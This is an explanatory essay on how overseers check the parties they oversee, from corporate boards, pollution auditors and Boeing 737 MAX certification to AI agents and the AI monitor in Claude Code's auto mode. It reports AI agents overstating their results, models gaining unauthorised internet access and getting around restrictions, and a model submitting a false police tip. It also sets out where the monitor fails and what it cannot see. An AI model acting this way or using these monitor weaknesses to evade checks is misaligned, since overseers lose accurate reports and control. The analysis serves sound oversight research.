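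This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in real people. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. In Anthropic's experiment, testers did refuse dangerous commands less often as a session went on, but even fresh testers refused only about 17% of them, so it is unrealistic to assume that a reviewer starts out perfect. Turan also chose difficult actions and classed two thirds of them as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictions for a real company, though some companies plausibly already escalate too much.

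Fatigue raises the threshold for escalation, because each review makes later ones less reliable. Suppose a reviewer who is past capacity recognises 60% of dangerous actions, and five equally dangerous ones are still to come. If one more review lowers the chance of recognising each of the five by 2 percentage points, the reviewer will miss 0.1 more of them on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if it catches at least 0.1 dangerous actions on average, so the action must have at least a 17% chance of being dangerous (0.1 ÷ 0.6). Without fatigue, a much smaller chance might be enough.

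It can also be hard to agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions as each one. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87. Real people might disagree more or less, but a company would still have to decide whose tolerance for risk the guard should follow.

### How review quality changes the workload

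How many cases people need to review also depends on the AI agent and on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026) estimates how much human review different AI models would need before a company could rely on them. Under the same assumption about the reviewers, people would have to review 39.2% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

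The assumed strength of the reviewers can affect these shares more than the choice of model. With the weakest reviewers considered, the shares rise to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. With the strongest, they fall to 27.2% and 25.6%, so the models barely differ.

Less accurate reviewers need to see more cases to reach the same overall accuracy. Suppose an agent handles 70% of cases correctly, reviewers get 90% right, and the company wants 80% right overall. The company can reach that target if reviewers check a random half of the cases (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8). If reviewers get only 80% right, they have to check every case.

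*READY or Not* finds the same problem on a larger scale. When the assumed success rate of human review drops from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that need review rises by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies examined send every case to a person. These calculations assume that the success rate doesn't depend on how many cases reviewers handle. If reviewers tire as they do in Turan's simulation, sending them more cases would lower their success rate, and the company would then need them to review even more.

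## What if the overseer depends on reports from those it oversees?

Suppose a division of a company has run 20 pilot projects, and 15 of them lost money. Its manager sends the board accurate, detailed papers on only the other five. A director who studies the papers for ten hours instead of one will understand those five projects better and may become more confident in the division, but will learn nothing about the 15 failures because the papers don't cover them. If the board had picked five projects at random, the chance of picking only the profitable ones would have been about 1 in 15,500.

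Boards often work from a selection like this. Management gave the Israeli boards a single option in 99% of decisions, so somebody else had already discarded the alternatives.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this kind of selection should defeat itself. Grossman wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to executives and boards.

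Suppose an executive knows how good a project is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. The executive can show the board proof of the score or say nothing, but cannot forge the proof. If the board assumed that a silent executive had an average project, worth 50, every executive with a score above 50 would show it. The scores still hidden would average 25, so a sensible board would lower its estimate to 25. Executives with scores between 25 and 50 would then gain by showing theirs. This repeats until only an executive with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from showing it. Economists call this process unraveling, and it lets the board learn the score without investigating.

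Unraveling works only if the board knows that the executive has the evidence and which results the executive would want to hide. Showing the evidence must be free, and faking it must be impossible or too risky. The board must also treat silence with enough suspicion.

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that doubt about whether any evidence exists is enough to stop the process. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the executive has not evaluated the project, and the board can't tell an executive who has no score from one who is hiding a bad one. Executives will then hide every score below about 33. Half of the silent executives have no evidence, and their projects are worth 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The board's best estimate for a silent executive is therefore about 33, so an executive with a lower score gains nothing by reporting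 it.

Disclosure can also do harm, for example by revealing a trade secret to competitors. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. If an executive loses 10 points by showing the evidence, scores below 20 stay hidden. An executive with a score of 20 would be left with 10 after disclosing, which is also the average of the hidden scores.

People also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players in that role revealed high numbers and withheld many low ones, and they earned more by doing so because the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Repeated feedback made the guessers more sceptical, but overseers seldom get such feedback, since a fault that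 nobody reported may never be discovered.

An overseer can make omissions more informative by deciding beforehand what every report must contain. A board that receives the same operating figures every month will notice when they are missing, and it knows that management has them. One of the Israeli boards was in this position when its chief executive stopped supplying the figures.

### The case for a friendly board

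Stricter oversight may lead an executive to share less information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive, who knows things about the company that the board does not. Sharing this information gets the chief executive better advice, but it also helps the board see when to overrule them, and the chief executive values being in control. A more independent board intervenes more readily, which gives the chief executive more reason to withhold information. A board that is too strict may therefore know too little to advise or monitor well, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one.

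Suppose a strict board learns of 30% of the company's serious problems and acts on all of them, while a friendly board learns of 80% and acts on half. The friendly board deals with 40% of the problems and the strict one with 30%. But if the friendly board acts on only a third of the problems it learns of, it deals with about 27%, and the strict board does better.

The result depends on three assumptions: the chief executive controls what the board learns, wants the board's advice, and cannot get that advice without also helping the board monitor. Companies can weaken the first by letting internal auditors report directly to the board and having directors meet staff without the chief executive. They can also assign advice and monitoring to different bodies. Adams and Ferreira compare single boards with two-tier systems, in which a separate board supervises management.

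A more basic objection is that friendliness weakens discipline. An executive who expects the board to be lenient has less reason to avoid problems, so more of them may occur. The model is also more convincing for business difficulties than for misconduct. An executive might tell a sympathetic board that a new product is struggling, since the directors may be able to help, but would have little reason to tell any board about falsifying the accounts.

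Evidence from takeovers suggests that both effects are real. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, Schmidt (2015) used social ties between chief executives and directors as a sign of a friendly board. Investors reacted better to acquisitions by companies with friendly boards when advice was likely to be especially valuable, and worse when monitoring was more important.

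### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Many overseers hire or require an outside auditor to check what they are told. The auditor's report may be no more reliable than the firm's own if the firm chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit, but each plant hired its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

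Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants. This trial was separate from the one that doubled inspections. About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

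- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent a separate technical team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so the auditors seem to have written down whatever number would pass.

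Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. This was a modest drop, equal to about a fifth of the typical variation in readings between plants.

Reported pollution therefore rose while actual pollution fell. The researchers knew this only because they took their own measurements. A regulator with only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had made things worse. When the overseen party can influence a report, a rise in reported faults may mean more misconduct or more honesty.

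Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more honestly where they had been assigned at random. This suggests that they already knew how to take accurate readings. But the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses, because the same plants got all four. A regulator that adopted only one might achieve much less.

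Financial auditors face a similar conflict. The companies they audit pay them and, as Dyck and colleagues found, may drop them for exposing a fraud.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes an overseer lets employees of the organisation it oversees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify, on its behalf, that designs meet safety rules. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

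Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first described MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system that would operate only in rare conditions. Boeing later raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

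The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing's documents described a weaker system than the one it had built, so more time reading them would not have helped those engineers much.

In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing's submissions also never presented MCAS as a complete system whose overall effects the FAA could evaluate.

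In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated unexpectedly, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

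The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so missing information was not the only failure. But an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The FAA would need far more engineers to do all the certification itself. Boeing's employees also know the aircraft better than outsiders do, but their knowledge helps the FAA only if they can report bad news without harming their careers.

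In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but changed its incentives. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

### When an AI agent writes the report

People who use AI agents for long tasks often read only the agent's summary of what it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so someone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the methods.

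Results from two models on one task do not show how common such overstatement is or what causes it. An agent can mislead without trying to, even when its statements are accurate, for example by reporting its best result but not how many attempts it made. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an agent that tries 20 such methods has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95^20). A reader who sees only that method can't tell whether it passed by luck, and neither can a developer who trusts the code because it passed its tests.

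An AI agent has less control over the evidence than an executive does, because its developer or user can record every command and result automatically. The overseer then doesn't need to rely on the agent to disclose anything, but still has to find time to read the records.

Overseers can read less if they repeat some of the measurements themselves. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, three of them exaggerated. An overseer who reruns the experiments behind four randomly chosen claims has about an even chance of testing at least one of the exaggerated ones. If the overseer finds an exaggeration, they can check the remaining claims before relying on any of them. The overseer should choose which claims to test, because an agent asked for evidence could pick its best results.

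### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies also decide what outsiders learn about them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher figure as plausible.

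METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had less information for another review that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company did not change its conclusions.

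Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have comparable access.

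The main terms differ as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | METR controls its methods and conclusions; in its first high-access assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, for certain sensitive information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
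| Who can delay or block publication? | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays, and Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |

The assessments at OpenAI vary in scope. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A company can use a narrow scope to steer assessors away from its weakest areas, as in the example of the manager's five profitable projects, but a narrow scope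 may also just reflect how much a small team can do in six weeks.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, publishing it early could help attackers. But a long delay could mean that the public learns of a problem only after the company has replaced the model. At Anthropic, redaction has so far limited what readers can learn more than delay has. For example, METR published its November assessment of AI's effect on research speed a week after its access to the data ended.

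Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, which began before the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is Verrecchia's case of costly disclosure. Readers cannot tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding bad news, so it can stay silent without them assuming the worst. The concern about trade secrets is real, but it also gives companies a reason to seek broad powers to redact. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

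An evaluator who has seen the hidden evidence can tell readers how much it mattered. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, which may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's full findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see anything withheld from the public. These rights protect the evaluators' conclusions from editing, but readers must still take much of the reasoning on trust.

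Conversations with staff are harder to protect. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Restricting conversations with employees could leave problems undiscovered, since employees supply more than half of the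 tips that uncover fraud in other organisations.

The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors get their access and powers from the law. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the plants could no longer choose or pay them and someone else repeated their measurements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI still chose its assessors and must approve the people Transluce sends. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

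## Can an AI monitor do the checking?

An AI monitor can read each command before it runs, so it does not depend on the agent's own report. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts, includes such a monitor. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

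### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. It also skips edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review those later with version control. The monitor checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Users can write rules that let particular commands skip the check, but auto mode suspends rules known to let almost any code run.

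The monitor is a language model that judges each action in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step about the same information and makes the final decision.

The monitor bases its decision on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since a web page or file might contain text meant to manipulate an AI model. Without those results, the monitor can lack information it needs. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the monitor cannot see the list that shows whose job it is.

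More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. The monitor also considers what the user has authorised. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, is too vague to justify deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

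When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, who then approves actions by hand. If no user is present, the session ends instead. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without taking any of the user's time.

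### How much auto mode catches

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. In an earlier test, the monitor missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with Anthropic employees. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

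In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, but this request did not authorise overwriting the change's history.

The second stage of the check causes many of the misses. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed about two and a half times as many dangerous ones as the first stage would have alone.

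Anthropic's comparison of flagged customer sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. It counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database, and the gap persisted at every other severity level it tested.

Some users choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each command by hand when a session touches production systems, the live systems a business runs on. Suppose serious harm occurs in 15% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the others, in either mode. If 38% of the manual sessions and 10% of the monitored ones touch production systems, the overall rates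 of serious harm will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the monitor has prevented no harm.

Selection could also hide some of the monitor's benefit. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, so a monitored session may contain many more actions that could go wrong. Anthropic could measure the monitor's effect more clearly by randomly assigning the mode to users who have no preference.

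Apollo Research, an outside tester, also looked for the monitor's weaknesses in a two-week trial. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the monitor more information about the user's environment. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, the updated monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

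Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the rate for new ones may be slightly higher. If the monitor had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Anthropic warns that the 7% does not describe ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

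Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the monitor, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance.

### When permission is unclear

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test with vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling computing jobs or deleting old files. For each one, they decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names.

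The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected something off limits. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%), partly because the monitor does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. Among the changes it did check, the monitor blocked 27 of 91 forbidden ones (30%) and 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%), so in this test it could not tell them apart.

The monitor blocked more changes when the stakes were higher, but it was hardly better at telling which ones were permitted. When requests concerned production or shared systems instead of low-impact ones, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the share of permitted changes that it blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

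An 81% miss rate is compatible with the 11% in Anthropic's experiment because the testers' commands there were plainly dangerous, while cancelling a job is fine if the job is the user's own and wrong if it is a colleague's. Ji and colleagues also say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The miss rate in real work depends on how common each kind of danger is. If one dangerous action in ten involves unclear permission and the rest are plainly dangerous, miss rates of 81% and 11% give an overall rate of 18%. If half involve unclear permission, the overall rate is 46%.

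In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three coding agents, each with its own monitor. The monitors missed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. These figures can't be used to rank the monitors, because each monitor judged a different agent's actions, and Claude Code attempted only 24 forbidden ones.

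It is debatable whether most of these were the monitors' mistakes. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's commands, such as a rule that the user may delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the rules to each request and submitted the same actions again:

| Coding agent | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
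|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests is 67% here but 54% above because its monitor gave different answers when the researchers repeated the test. Over three rounds, it missed 13 (54%), 10 (42%) and 16 (67%) of the same 24 actions.

Using a stronger model as the monitor did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code missed 1 of 24 instead of 10, but this was because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. False alarms in a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The monitors lacked information, and a more capable model cannot reliably guess a rule it has not been given.

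Once the monitors knew the rules, other information became useful. In another test with nine models, stating the rules cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier commands cut it to 2%. Auto mode hides these results from its monitor to protect it from manipulation, which probably makes the monitor somewhat less accurate.

The agents benefited even more from clear rules. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent attempted a forbidden action. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the test's answer key, so the rules covered every case. Users writing their own rules would probably leave gaps.

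### The case for AI monitors

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who approve agents' actions all day "do a good job" at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared these reviewers to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

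Amazon instead holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if that person did not approve each step. Amazon's activity logs identify each agent separately and record whom it was working for. Amazon also limits each agent's permissions and prohibits some destructive actions outright. Amazon sells tools for building agents, so it benefits if customers let agents run with fewer interruptions. Holding people responsible gives them a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it does not by itself stop an agent from deleting a database.

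AI monitors can check every action, and auto mode's monitor did no worse as sessions grew longer, unlike the paid testers. AI monitors can also search far more records than people can. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per record, one person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read the whole collection and about 77 years to read only the flagged records.

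### Errors shared with the agent

Anthropic ran that scan after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents and examined three in depth. Auto mode's monitor would have blocked two of those three.

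Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that the systems it was attacking were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. The monitor accepted this reasoning and so found no real harm. Auto mode's monitor does not receive the agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to make this error.

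Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor does not remove every error they share. In all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and the monitor use models from the same company, and Qwen Code uses the same model for both. An error that leads a model to attempt an action as the agent may also lead it to approve that action as the monitor.

Early tests of auto mode provide weak evidence that the agent and the monitor share errors. The monitor missed 17% of the dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may exist because data leaks are easier to recognise than actions that go slightly beyond a user's request.

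A company could choose a monitor from a different developer. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, miss rates on the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%. The model that best separated forbidden from permitted actions still blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

### False alarms at scale

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor checks everything. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would accumulate twenty false alarms, enough to return control to the user, after an average of about 5,000 harmless actions.

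The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of a monitor's success. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the monitor is useful. But in a session with 26 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996^26). False alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. To find out how many blocks were justified, someone at Gusto would have to read a sample of them.

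The number of false alarms matters more when a person has to review each one. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million records, but the four serious incidents involved only seven runs. The company could not have read all the flagged records, so it needed a second round of AI review, and the result still depended on an AI model's judgement.

### Who checks the monitor?

In an earlier search, in July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The agent overlooked a set of records that contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found the records in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, the outside evaluator, and might otherwise not have noticed the gap.

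Philadelphia police took 81 days to learn of another fault, even though it happened on a public website. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. It reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip falsely suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

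The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The spam label may have prevented any harm to an investigation, but it did not alert Anthropic to the fault. Only a check before submission can stop the first false tip, though a monitor that finds it afterwards can help the company prevent more.

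Here too, the instructions had a gap. They prohibited Claude from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that only compared actions with the written rules might have let the tip through. Most people would know without a rule that they should not invent evidence about a murder, so a monitor also has to recognise harm that the rules do not mention.

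The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". In other cases, models exploited a software flaw or got around a restriction on data. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

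Anthropic had already built a monitor that can block an action during a test, end the task and alert a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The false tip involved neither, because the task required Claude to use real web pages. Checking such a monitor therefore means looking for kinds of faults it was not designed to find, as well as measuring how often it catches the expected ones.

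### What people should still review

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own testers refused few dangerous commands. A developer who reviews three important changes a day has more time for each than a tester who has already answered 50 routine prompts. The developer also knows things the monitor may not, such as which files belong to a colleague.

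A user's own review of changes is most useful when the monitor checks them too. Auto mode replaces approval prompts, so a user who switches back to manual approval loses the monitor's check. For plainly dangerous commands, switching reduces misses only if the user catches more than the monitor's 89%. The best group in Hossain's experiment caught 76% of unsafe requests.

If the user instead reviews the actions the monitor has allowed and recognises 60% of the dangerous ones, the combined miss rate falls from 11% to 4.4%. But the testers refused only about 5% of the commands the monitor had missed. At that rate, the combined miss rate would still be over 10%.

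Some users already divide the work this way. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health uses auto mode in every session, according to Vorwerck, but has set it not to approve emails or other messages to people.

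## How should an overseer divide a fixed amount of attention?

An overseer with a fixed amount of time should move minutes between tasks until the last minute spent on each prevents the same expected harm. If one more minute on risky cases would prevent $20 of harm, and the last minute on routine cases prevents only $2, the overseer should move time from the routine cases to the risky ones. Some tasks should get no time, because even the first minute on them would prevent less harm than a minute spent elsewhere.

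For a single case, the expected harm averted is the same product as in the escalation rule,

p × d(t) × H,

except that the chance of recognising the harm in time, d(t), now depends on the number of minutes, t, that a reviewer spends on the case. The first few minutes usually raise d(t) the most, so it rarely pays to spend the whole budget on the one riskiest case.

### Twenty hours of review

Consider a company whose AI agents take 10,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and whose reviewers have 20 hours a week to check them. Every rate in this example is an assumption, and to begin with, all harmful actions do the same damage. The reviewers could spend their time in three ways:

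| Use of the 20 hours | Time per action | Assumed detection rate | Harmful actions among those read | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 | 7 seconds | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Read 400 at random | 3 minutes | 60% | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Read the 400 ranked riskiest | 3 minutes | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |

Glancing at every action finds about twice as many harmful ones as reading a random few properly, because the first seconds of reading are the most productive. But using a good ranking to choose what to read, for example from an AI monitor's risk scores, finds almost ten times as many as glancing.

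The reviewers can improve on 4.8 by spending more time on the top of the list. Suppose the riskiest 100 actions include five harmful ones and the next 300 include three. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a detection curve from the mathematical theory of search:

d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. A detection rate of 60% after three minutes means that κ is about 3.3 minutes. The allocation rule then gives each of the top 100 actions seven minutes and each of the other 300 only 100 seconds. Reviewers find 88% of the first group's harmful actions and 40% of the second's, or 5.6 in total, in the same 20 hours.

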